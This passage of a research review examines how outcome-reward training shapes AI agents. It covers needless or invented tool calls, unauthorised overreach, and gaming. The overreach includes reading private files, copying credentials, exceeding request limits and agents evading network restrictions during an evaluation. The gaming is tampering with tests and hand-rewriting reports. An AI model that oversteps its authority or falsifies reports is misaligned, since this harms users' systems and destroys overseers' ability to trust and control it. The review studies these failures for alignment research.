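Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) report the tripling in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on examples of using a Python interpreter, then trained them on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. On AIME competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool calls per attempt. Calls also rose in the models with 3 and 32 billion parameters, so chance alone is an unlikely cause. The length bias of the original GRPO cannot explain the rise either, because DAPO gives equal weight to the tokens of long and short attempts in a group.

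Zeng and colleagues call this the outcome-reward trap. In their account, an agent that maximises its expected reward should call a tool when

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{call}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no call}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C,$$

where $R$ is the reward for a correct answer, $\Delta C$ is the extra cost of the call, and $\lambda$ is the reward lost per unit of cost. An outcome reward sets $\lambda$ to zero, so a call is worth making even if it raises the chance of a correct answer by a hundredth of a percentage point. This is sound, but it covers only calls that help at least a little. If a call changes nothing, both sides are zero and the agent has no reason to prefer it. The trap therefore explains wasteful calls, not inert ones.

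The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tool calls in brackets. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems. The first column gives results for the original models, so the differences between the first and second columns include the effect of fine-tuning.

| Model and problems | Original model | After outcome reward | After adding a price per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 60.7% (1.5) | 92.3% (2.2) | 92.4% (0.3) |
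| 7B, AIME 2024 | 10.4% (1.4) | 40.0% (4.5) | 35.8% (2.3) |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 2.9% (1.5) | 23.3% (8.6) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, GSM8K | 91.4% (1.0) | 94.1% (0.5) | 94.9% (0.1) |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% (1.4) | 56.9% (3.2) | 59.2% (1.5) |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 15.0% (1.4) | 54.7% (4.1) | 53.3% (1.7) |

On the AIME problems, accuracy rose with the number of calls, so many of the extra calls may have helped. The larger model also became more selective, although its reward did not penalize calls. It made two to three times as many calls on the hard problems but half as many on the easy ones.

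Zeng and colleagues argued that the calls were excessive by comparing them with an upper bound. From 1,024 attempts per problem, they estimated the largest number of calls the fine-tuned model used in a correct attempt, then averaged this number over the problems. The models trained by reinforcement learning exceeded this bound. But a model that has learned to solve harder problems may need more calls than the fine-tuned model ever used in a correct attempt, so exceeding the bound doesn't show that the calls were useless.

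The last column is better evidence. Zeng and colleagues continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. On GSM8K, the smaller model went from 2.2 calls to 0.3 and was just as accurate. On AIME 2024, its accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but that is only 10 of 240 attempts. Most of its calls were therefore unnecessary, at least once it had learned to work without them, though it may have relied on some of them before the extra training.

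Blocking the calls would settle this, and another comparison by Zeng and colleagues comes close. They tested ReTool-32B, a model trained with the recipe they followed, on GSM8K with and without tools. They reported results separately for easy and hard problems, sorted by the model's own results without tools, so luck in those attempts makes tools look too harmful on the easy problems and too helpful on the hard ones. Combining the two sets avoids this bias. Over the whole benchmark, the model solved about 95% of the problems without tools and 89% with them, making roughly three calls per problem, so the calls did not help and probably did harm.

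This could be a habit from harder problems that spread to easy ones. But the 32-billion-parameter model in the table, trained in much the same way, made only one call for every two GSM8K problems. Similar agents differ so much that a single training run is weak evidence of how outcome reward affects calls on easy tasks.

Commercial models also vary in how often they make needless tool calls. On the GSM8K problems that each model usually solved without tools, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per problem and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.98. Their developers have not published enough about the training for anyone to tell whether the reward caused the difference.

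### About one call per problem

An agent may make needless calls after training because it already made them before. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, trained models that could use a search engine and a Python interpreter. The table shows the calls per problem for Qwen2.5-7B with only a prompt that explained the tools, and after ordinary GRPO training.

| Problems | Calls before | Calls after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
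|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.08 | 64.6% | 90.8% |
| MATH | 1.54 | 0.97 | 78.2% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 6.7% | 23.3% |

After training, the agent made about one call per problem regardless of difficulty. Calls per problem rose sharply on AIME 2024, fell on MATH, and did not change on GSM8K. The untrained model solved 90.2% of the GSM8K problems without tools, so most of the calls there were probably needless before and after training.

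Once almost every attempt contains a tool call, outcome reward can hardly remove the call, even if it does slight harm, because few attempts without one remain for comparison. Chen and colleagues found that existing training methods produced very few tool-free attempts. They forced at least 2 of the 16 attempts at each question to be tool-free by telling the model not to use tools and disabling any calls it still made. This is close to the test of blocking calls, since the researchers decided which attempts went without tools. However, they used these attempts for training and did not report how the success rate of these attempts compared with that of the rest. Such a comparison would not isolate the effect of the calls perfectly, because the instruction to avoid tools could also change how the model reasons.

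The forced attempts alone did not prevent needless calls. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, an agent trained with the forced attempts but without a penalty for tool calls made 3.49 calls per question. With the penalty it made 1.99, and its answers were slightly better (an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, of 54.1 against 51.2), so the extra calls had no visible benefit. One possible reason for them is that tool-free attempts at these questions mostly fail, so training strongly reinforces searching in the other attempts, including unnecessary searches.

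In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) used outcome reward to train a model to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model could check its arithmetic with a calculator. Its calls also settled at about one per attempt, up from just under one, although it could take up to ten turns. After 100 training steps, its accuracy had risen from 35.8% to 56.6%. A model trained for as long without a calculator reached 50.6%, so the tool probably helped.

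It is less clear that each call helped. In one successful attempt, the agent had to make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. It worked out that (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) is correct before entering the expression into the calculator. Its fine-tuning data included many examples like this, because Xu and Wang had added a calculator call to confirm solutions that were already correct.

An agent that habitually checks its solutions with a calculator will make more calls as it finds more solutions, even if the checks change nothing. Scans became more common in the same way when training favoured thorough plans. Xu and Wang counted only total calls. To separate this effect from direct reinforcement, a researcher could compare how likely the agent is to call the calculator just after finding a solution, before and after training.

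### Web searches for mathematics problems

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that agents can carry useful tool calls over to tasks that don't need them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter is useful. In each run they attached one cue, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index, to every factual question. The cue carried no information about whether a question needed a search. After 30 steps of GRPO, they tested the agent on mathematics problems with and without the cue.

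| Cue on factual questions in training | Search rate on DeepMath, with and without cue | Search rate on GSM8K, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| "Reference" label | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

Yang and colleagues call this a spurious correlation because the cue makes the agent much more likely to use the tool, but using the tool does not raise the chance of success.

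Agents trained without any cue serve as a control. Even when the test problems included a cue, these agents searched on at most 3.9% of them, compared with at most 0.4% before training. Ordinary outcome reward had taught them to search for facts, but this hardly changed their behaviour on mathematics. When two kinds of task are easy to tell apart, searching learned on one can spread very little to the other.

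With a cue, the agent made a mistake about which observation mattered, like the CoinRun agents that ran to the right because the coin had always been there. Training correctly reinforced searches on factual questions. But the cue never appeared on a mathematics problem during training, so training could not reinforce a needless search in that situation after a lucky success or discourage one after a failure. When the agent later saw the cue on a mathematics problem, it applied its useful habit of searching there too.

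Further runs support this. Yang and colleagues moved some of the cues to mathematics problems, so the agent could learn that the cue did not call for a search. The tag instruction still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 percentage points when 20% of the cues were on mathematics problems, but the effect disappeared at 30%.

Code-like cues attached to the mathematics problems in training had no comparable effect. They led to few extra Python calls on factual questions, no more than in agents trained without the cue. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent must first learn to use a tool well before a cue can trigger it. Accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. This fits the idea of spread, since if training barely reinforces Python calls, there is little to spread. But search and Python differ in other ways too,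 so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competence.

The effect also depended on the cue's meaning. When Yang and colleagues attached the code-like cues to factual questions instead, the cues raised searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 percentage points. They trained each agent only once, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. However, all three search cues raised searches on both sets of problems.

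### Calling tools that are missing or irrelevant

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents refrain from calling tools when no call could help. They wrote requests that require one specific tool, such as a question about the current time in a particular village, and withheld that tool. In one test the agent had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. A second model judged whether the agent invented a tool or used the wrong one.

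They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on tasks that require tools, with and without a written reasoning step before each call.

| Model | Invents a missing tool | Misuses or invents a tool when given an irrelevant one | Reward on training-type tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

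After training, the agent was better at its tasks but called tools far more often when it didn't need them. Its score on one instruction-following benchmark fell only slightly, from 62.4% to 59.8%, and it improved on an independent test of tool use, so a general decline does not explain the needless calls.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the problem is more closely associated with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. However, the agent without reasoning also learned much less, which weakens their comparison. Comparing versions of the two agents that earned the same reward would show how much of the difference is due to reasoning itself. Some separate evidence also suggests that reasoning plays a role. When Qwen3-8B had only an irrelevant tool, switching on its reasoning mode raised the failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8%, with no change to its parameters.

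Training on GSM8K without any tools also raised both failure rates. That run had no tool calls to reinforce directly, so some other effect of the mathematics training must have carried over to requests for tools. The model may have become more willing to answer, since declining a mathematics problem never earns the reward. A researcher could test this by mixing in unsolvable problems and rewarding the model for declining them.

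Instructing the agent not to use tools that were not provided barely helped, as it still invented a missing tool in 87.5% of cases. Yin and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the better one. In the preferred response, the agent called the tool if it was available and said it was missing if it was not. This lowered the two failure rates to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the reward on ordinary tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues regard such a loss as unavoidable with current methods, but a test of one preference dataset on one model is weak evidence for that claim.

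### What a price on calls achieves

To address the misplaced searches, Yang and colleagues penalized unnecessary tool calls. They define a call as necessary if a competent model cannot answer the question correctly without the tool. Calls for convenience, such as simple arithmetic or double-checking, count as unnecessary. GPT-5 Nano judged every call based on the question, the type of tool and the input. Each unnecessary call carried a penalty of 0.5, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

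With the search penalty, searches on mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without a cue. Accuracy held up in most comparisons. On GSM8K problems with the web index label, it was 92.8% with the penalty and 83.0% without it. On DeepMath problems with that label, agents trained with the penalty scored 55.2%, compared with 59.0% for agents trained with neither the cue nor the penalty. Yang and colleagues report no results on factual questions for agents trained with the penalty, so it may also have suppressed useful searches.

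A call that is unnecessary in this sense can still affect the outcome, because the definition refers to a competent model, while the causal advantage depends on what this agent would do at this point. A small model may need a calculator for a sum that a better model can do unaided, and double-checking sometimes catches an error.

A larger penalty for tool calls discourages more useful ones. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time without a tool. If the judge calls the tool unnecessary and the penalty is 0.5, using it once must raise the success rate to 100% to offset the penalty. In the scheme of Zeng and colleagues, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a correct attempt loses 0.05 for each call. A first call then offsets its penalty if it raises the success rate from 50% to 51.3%. Zeng and colleagues still cut the number of calls by more than half.

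GRPO can make a small penalty on tool calls as strong as a large one, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy problem succeed and four of them include one call. With outcome reward alone, every advantage is zero. With a penalty for each call, the attempts without a call get an advantage of +1 and those with a call get −1, whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.01.

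Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards helps remove useless calls but can also remove useful ones. Suppose a call raises the chance of success from 95% to 100% and reduces the reward by only 0.01, so it is clearly worth making. In a group of four attempts with the call and four without, all eight succeed 81% of the time, and the update then strongly discourages the call. In the other groups, at least one attempt without the call fails, so the update encourages the call, but less strongly. On average, the advantages of the four attempts with the call add up to about −3, so training makes the call rarer. Without the division, the sum would be slightly positive.

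Chen and colleagues vary the price with the difficulty of the question. If $d$ is the share of attempts that fail, they multiply the reward of an attempt by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c - c_{\min})},$$

where $c$ is its number of calls, $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number in any correct attempt at the question, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the price. Take $\beta = 1$ and an attempt with one more call than necessary. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, a correct attempt keeps 53% of its reward. If only 2 succeed, it keeps 92%.

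Averaged over nine benchmarks, the method, which also gives some tokens more weight, made 18% to 25% fewer calls than GRPO and scored 7% to 10% higher, depending on the model. Most of the calls it avoided were searches. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter agent still made 1.01 calls per problem, compared with 1.08 for GRPO. The agent may have learned to avoid tools only when an instruction forbade them. Nearly all its attempts without that instruction may still have included a call, leaving almost no call-free attempts to compare them with.

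A reward can also discourage extra calls without a separate penalty for them. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks made up of several sub-questions. An attempt that solves $q$ sub-questions with $p$ calls earns $2q/(p+1)$, so solving three sub-questions earns 1.5 with three calls but only 0.86 with six. Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO raised the precision of its calls from 27.4% to 47.8% and the completeness of its solutions from 27.7% to 47.4%. These gains are measured against the untrained model, so they don't show how much of the improvement in precision came from dividing by the number of calls.

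Preference training can also reduce tool calls. Zeng and colleagues used DPO to train ReTool-32B to prefer correct solutions with few calls over solutions with many. On GSM8K, its calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 per problem and its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. The preference pairs directly contrast few calls with many, whereas outcome reward is the same for two correct solutions however many calls they make.

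Some developers set a hard limit on calls per attempt. Chen and colleagues object that a limit can cut off attempts at problems that need many steps. It also doesn't prevent needless calls below the limit, such as a single calculation on every easy problem.

### When the price comes too early

Chen and colleagues warn that a strong penalty on tool calls early in training may also lead to a policy that avoids tools, because the agent explores them too little to find out when they help.

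Figures from the same work show why this could happen. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B did much worse on GSM8K when a prompt told it how to use tools than when it had none. An agent this bad at using tools would do better to avoid them even if calls carried no penalty. Suppose a call raises the success rate by 2 percentage points now and would raise it by 20 after practice. A penalty equivalent to 5 points means that each call lowers the expected reward at the start, so training makes calls rarer. The agent gets less practice, and once it almost never calls the tool, it has few chances to learn the benefit.

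Chen and colleagues did not test early penalties separately, but they found that a very large $\beta$ lowered accuracy. The choice of $\beta$ made little difference in the first 25 or so steps, when most attempts fail and their formula therefore keeps the penalty low. Zeng and colleagues also avoided an early penalty by introducing it only after the agent had trained on outcome reward.

Penalizing tool calls from the start of training does not necessarily teach an agent to avoid them. Ye and colleagues penalized extra calls throughout training, and their agents still solved more sub-questions, but those agents could also earn reward for each sub-question that a call solved. An inexperienced agent has less to gain from trying a tool when only the final answer is rewarded.

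Tool use can also collapse when calls aren't penalized. When Xu and Wang trained their Countdown agent with GRPO, both its calls and its reward collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute this to noisy updates caused by dividing by an unstable standard deviation, but the run also used different sampling settings from their more stable runs, so the cause is uncertain. An experiment on early penalties would therefore need a run with no penalty for comparison, a run with a penalty from the start, and a run that introduces the same penalty after the agent has learned to use the tool. The researcher would then have to test all the agents on tasks that can't be solved without the tool, where agents that avoid it would fail.

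## Whether outcome reward increases unauthorised actions

A needless tool call mostly wastes time and money, whereas an unauthorised action can do damage even in an attempt that succeeds. Outcome reward can certainly make overreach more common when overreach pays. The concern here is that training might also reinforce overreach that merely accompanies success. The argument runs as follows:

1. Agents overreach in some of their training attempts.
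2. Among attempts at the same task, overreach is more common in successes than in failures.
3. The update turns some of this association into a higher probability of overreach.
4. Nothing else in training penalises overreach enough to offset the increase.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, and the third depends on why overreach and success go together.

### How often agents overreach

Agents often take unauthorised actions in tests designed to elicit them. Qu and colleagues' benchmark has 500 scenarios, which they used for about 7,500 runs across four agent products and six models. They call a run overeager if the agent takes at least one unauthorised action that changes something or reads from a sensitive location. In three products with permissive defaults (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), 5.4% to 27.7% of runs were overeager, depending on the product and the model. In OpenHands,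 which asks before continuing, the figure was 0.2% to 4.5%. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about three quarters of those the automatic judge had flagged were overeager.

Agents also overreached more when the request didn't state what the user consented to. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 requests in two versions, identical except that one included this statement. Removing it raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overreached from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect may be this large only in scenarios especially sensitive to wording. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

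In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overreach. They tested four recent models in three frameworks at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents took an action the researchers had marked as unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 attempts.

Both studies compare finished models, products and prompts rather than the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show that training caused the overreach. Their rates also come from scenarios that include a temptation to overreach. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's completions.

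The argument depends on how often agents take unauthorised actions during training, and developers publish little about this. In some training environments the rate must be close to zero because there is nothing to misuse, as when a sandbox contains only the project and no passwords. In others it is substantial. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) reports that a small model exceeded its limit on external requests in 27.1% of attempts before it was trained on the task.

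Developers could learn more about this from transcripts they already have. After some of its models had reached real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for signs of internet access. A similar search could count unauthorised actions separately in successful and failed attempts at each training task.

### Overreach in successes and failures

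In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, overreach occurred in 19.1% of the attempts that completed the task and, by their counts, in about 20% of those that did not. The completion rate and the rate of overreach were also uncorrelated across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework.

This is limited evidence against the second step. The comparison pools different tasks and models, which could hide an association within individual tasks. In addition, every task could be completed by permitted means. Overreach helps more when the permitted route is slow or blocked, as in the earlier case where an agent could upload its work only with a colleague's credential.

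Agents can also take unauthorised actions when they are struggling with a task. In one task, a user asked for a quarterly target that should have been in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the running processes, searched folders outside the workspace, and read a private finance file. It was still looking for the target when it ran out of steps. If training attempts with such searches failed in the same way, outcome reward would make the searches rarer.

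Qu and colleagues' comparison of products doesn't suggest that overreach helps either. OpenHands overreached the least and had the highest completion rate, at 74.8% compared with 69.9% to 73.5% for the others. But the products differ in many ways, and the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out.

Exploiting flaws in the environment was associated with full reward in a set of 25 games and similar tasks that allow such exploits. According to Shen's figures, an untrained model earned full reward in 75% of attempts with an exploit and 53% of attempts without one. Shen picked these tasks as illustrations, so the percentages are weak evidence about tasks in general. An exploit can also earn the reward directly, in which case the association is causal.

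### When breaking the rule pays

Shen's main experiment shows how outcome reward affects an agent when exceeding its authority helps it succeed. The agent completes computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an external service. Its instructions limit the number of requests, but nothing enforces the limit. Extra requests get more work done, and the reward measures the amount of work. Shen first verified that the agent could meet the basic goal within the limit, and that some way of exceeding the limit earned more reward than any permitted strategy.

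Shen trained a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters using GRPO. One version received only the task reward, and another received the task reward minus 1 point in any attempt that broke a rule. The table shows results from 48 attempts per model under each permission. Work is scored from 0 to 1.

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
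| Exceeded it and earned more than any permitted strategy could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Here we can compare the same model before and after training, and outcome reward clearly increased overreach. But the reinforcement was causal, because the extra requests produced the extra reward. Even an exact policy gradient would have favoured those requests.

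The result also depends on how the reward scored attempts. All three versions of the model met the basic goal in every attempt, so a reward that checked only this goal would have given every attempt the same score, and GRPO would have had nothing to learn from. Exceeding the authorised limit would not have raised the score, so the reward would not have influenced whether the model did it.

An agent can learn to overreach even when overreach increases reward in only a minority of its training tasks. Shen also trained a model on a mixture in which only a quarter of the tasks had a conflict between the reward and the rules. Early in training, this model broke the limit and increased its reward by doing so in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for a model trained only on conflict tasks. After 128 updates, the rate for the model trained on the mixture had reached 97.9%.

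Coding models behave similarly when cheating earns the reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports tests on problems whose automatic checks conflict with the instructions. The models rarely cheated before reinforcement learning. After training that rewarded cheating, a model previously taught a set of assigned rules cheated on 52% of the problems, compared with 13% for a model whose rules had been grounded in values. Their earlier training apparently affected how readily they took up the rewarded behaviour.

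### When breaking the rule makes no difference

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, report a result that appears to match Shen's. They trained agents on simulated system administration and customer service, with rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents rewarded only for the outcome solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. When Li and Shi also penalised each violation, nearly all attempts were free of violations.

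The interpretation of this result depends on whether breaking the rules helped the agents succeed. Li and Shi deliberately chose rules that do not determine whether the task succeeds, and the agents remained about as successful when they followed the rules. Li and Shi write that rule-breaking often raises apparent success in real deployments, but they did not measure such an effect.

The experiment also doesn't show that outcome reward taught the agents to break the rules. With the penalty, the share of violation-free attempts rose from near zero, which suggests that the models broke the rules almost every time from the start. Training on outcome alone did not change this. The theory predicts the same result for an inert action, so the result is not evidence of causal reinforcement or causal confusion. Violations that slightly reduced the chance of success could also have persisted, because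 so few attempts kept the rules.

Overreach that doesn't help an agent succeed can still become more common if it is part of a successful approach, as useless scans did when training favoured thorough plans. Suppose that when an agent works persistently, it is more likely to succeed but also more likely to search someone's private folder, even though the search never helps. Training that makes the agent more persistent will also make the searches more common.

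So the third step of the argument holds only in a weaker form. The exact update doesn't reinforce a useless search merely because it accompanies success, but it does reinforce the persistence that leads to the search. The biases of practical update rules could strengthen or weaken this effect.

Overreach can also spread from tasks that reward it to tasks that don't. Shen describes an agent whose training rewarded tampering with tests and reports. The agent then received a new kind of task, in which it had to repair software and publish the results of automatic checks. It repaired everything, ran the checks, and obtained accurate reports that everything had passed. It then rewrote the reports by hand, although the rules forbade this and it gained nothing by doing so.

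This is the closest example here of reinforcement learning producing an action that is both unauthorised and useless. A rewarded habit probably carried over to a situation where it had no use. The case is illustrative, and Shen does not use it to estimate how often this happens.

### Penalties for breaking rules along the way

Penalising forbidden actions directly lowers their reward regardless of how the attempt ends. In Li and Shi's method, a program checks each action against a list of rules and penalises the tokens of any action that breaks one. It also rewards the agent for doing what a rule requires, such as completing an overdue check. Li and Shi normalise these rewards separately from the outcome reward so that neither dominates the other.

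They also tested this on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter model. Destructive actions fell from 3.71 per attempt with outcome reward alone to 0.66 with the penalty. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent wasn't avoiding violations by doing nothing. But it solved only about 10% of the tasks with either method, so we can't tell from this test whether a capable agent would keep its success rate with the penalty.

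The improvement in the simulated tasks depended on more than the penalty. Li and Shi began training with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, because an update can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries. Without the examples and the credit for compliance, the agents did not reliably learn to be both successful and compliant. In a separate experiment on mathematical proofs, penalising errors without rewarding success reduced success to almost zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors was to stop attempting the proofs.

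Shen's penalty applies once to any attempt that breaks a rule, whereas Li and Shi's applies to each violation. Under Shen's scheme, an agent that has already broken one rule is not penalised further for breaking another. With perfect optimisation, compliance is the best strategy if Shen's penalty is larger than the difference between the best reward available by breaking the rules and the best available by keeping them.

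If a checker catches only a fraction $c$ of violations, the condition becomes stricter. For a violation that raises expected reward by $\Delta$, the penalty $\lambda$ must satisfy

$$c\lambda > \Delta.$$

Suppose overreach raises the success rate by ten percentage points and the penalty is 0.2. The penalty is large enough to discourage overreach if the checker catches every case. If it catches only a third of them, the expected penalty is below 0.07, so training still favours overreach. When overreach doesn't help the agent succeed, $\Delta$ is zero and any reliable penalty discourages it. An agent can also learn to prefer the violations that the checker misses.

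The agent that Shen trained with a penalty adjusted to how much it was allowed to do, rather than simply doing less. In one pair of tasks that differed only in the permission, it sent 9 requests under the strict limit and 17 under the generous one, without breaking either. On tasks with a kind of rule it had not met in training, about which evidence and approvals remain valid after a change of plan, it completed 89.1% without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone. Introducing the penalty after an agent had already learned to break the rules only partly removed the habit.

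These methods need rules that a program can check. In simulated airline service, Li and Shi found that a rule can forbid changes to a certain type of ticket but can't determine which of the permitted changes a customer wants. Whether an action is authorised often depends on the same kind of judgement. In another of their experiments, a model judged whether the agent had broken the rules. It caught every violation and only about 6% of its reports were false, but the agent trained on its verdicts solved none of its tasks and broke rules more than twice as often as the agent trained with fixed rules.

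Companies disclose few details of their training rewards, so it is hard to say how far the fourth step of the argument holds for the largest models. Overreach does not always increase from one model to the next. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports destructive action rates of 18% to 25% for Claude Mythos Preview and 40% to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, in tests where the evaluators had written the start of the model's response. The newer model's training may have discouraged such actions, but the comparison can't isolate the cause.

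### Instructions, permissions and persistence

Some of the variation in overreach must come from the product a model runs in, not from its training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of Qu and colleagues' runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, with the same parameters in both.

The permission settings are a plausible reason. Zhang and colleagues also used OpenHands, but in a test environment that did not block the unauthorised actions and gave every agent a way to ask the user. There, the average rates for the three frameworks were all between 18.1% and 19.7%. The tasks differed too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

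Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overreached in 14.0% of attempts, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. Asking may prevent overreach, since the simulated user refused any forbidden action the agent proposed. But an agent that is cautious for other reasons may both ask more and overreach less.

The effect of removing the consent statement shows that unclear instructions explain some overreach. But they can't explain the increase in Shen's experiment, because the instructions there stated the limit during both training and testing.

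According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI attributes unauthorised actions by GPT-5.6 to the model's persistence, which increases at high reasoning effort and when it is prompted to keep going. In one case from OpenAI's account, the model searched hidden folders for credentials and copied access tokens between machines to restart a job.

This explanation fits the example of the persistent agent, but independent tests give it little support so far. Zhang and colleagues measured overreach in 19.3% of attempts at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. For GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own framework, the rate fell from about 16% at low effort to 10.5% at high effort, the lowest of any configuration. However, the attempts lasted at most five minutes, and persistence may cause more trouble in jobs that run for hours.

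If persistence causes the unauthorised actions, outcome reward is an obvious candidate for its source, because agents that keep trying solve more tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made a coding agent explore more as it solved more tasks, although that exploration was legitimate. Fine-tuning on recordings of persistent agents could also make an agent persistent. To separate the two, a developer could run the same authorisation tests on the model before and after each stage of training.

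### What overreach shows about an agent's goals

People often treat overreach as a sign of what an agent wants. How much it reveals depends on its cause.

| Cause of the overreach | What it suggests about the agent |
|---|---|
| It raised the reward in training | The agent tends to pursue results, or reward, even against the rules |
| It belongs to a persistent way of working | The persistence is useful, but the particular action may have no purpose |
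| It spread from tasks where it was useful | The agent doesn't distinguish the situations well |
| The instructions were unclear | The agent may have misjudged what the user wanted |
| The product lets it act without asking | The agent has more freedom to act on whatever tendencies it has |

The most worrying view comes from a forum post titled *Your AIs don't do what you want, this is really bad*. It argues that training selects a policy for scoring well with graders, and that the resulting agent may try to work out what a grader would reward even when it is working for a user. On this view, circumventing permissions and disabling a failing test come from the same property, which the post calls reward hacking.

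Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected to a central assumption of such arguments in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that the trained agent need not value reward itself. An agent that gained reward by exceeding a limit may therefore have acquired a drive to finish more jobs, or a habit of sending requests, without any concept of a grader.

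In their 2025 behavioural selection model, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat this as an open question about which motivations training favours. In the model, a pattern of thinking gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to select it. An agent would do well by this standard if it wanted reward, if it performed well in training because this helped it reach some other long-term goal, or if it had a mix of narrower drives that together scored highly. Agents of all three kinds would receive the same reward if they behaved the same way in training.

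Unauthorised actions that achieve nothing are weak evidence for any of these motivations. An agent that wanted reward would have no reason to rewrite truthful reports or delete a backup if neither raised its score. A collection of habits explains such actions more easily, because an agent can follow a habit even when it achieves nothing.

We can learn more about what an agent is pursuing from unauthorised actions that earn reward, especially when the score doesn't match the quality of the work. Shen trained an agent on repair tasks in which the reward depended on reports about the repairs. Its score rose almost to the maximum while the repairs got worse, so the agent was not pursuing good repairs above all. It may have been pursuing reward, or only reports that said "pass". Researchers could help distinguish these two aims by changing the task so that passing reports no longer earned reward,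 and telling the agent about the change.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was overreach on a much larger scale. OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation got around their network restrictions and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. If so, the break-in served a purpose, which makes it a poor example of a useless action that training reinforced by accident. The agents' final aim is still uncertain, because understanding the scoring would help both an agent that wanted a high score and one that was only trying to find out what the task required.
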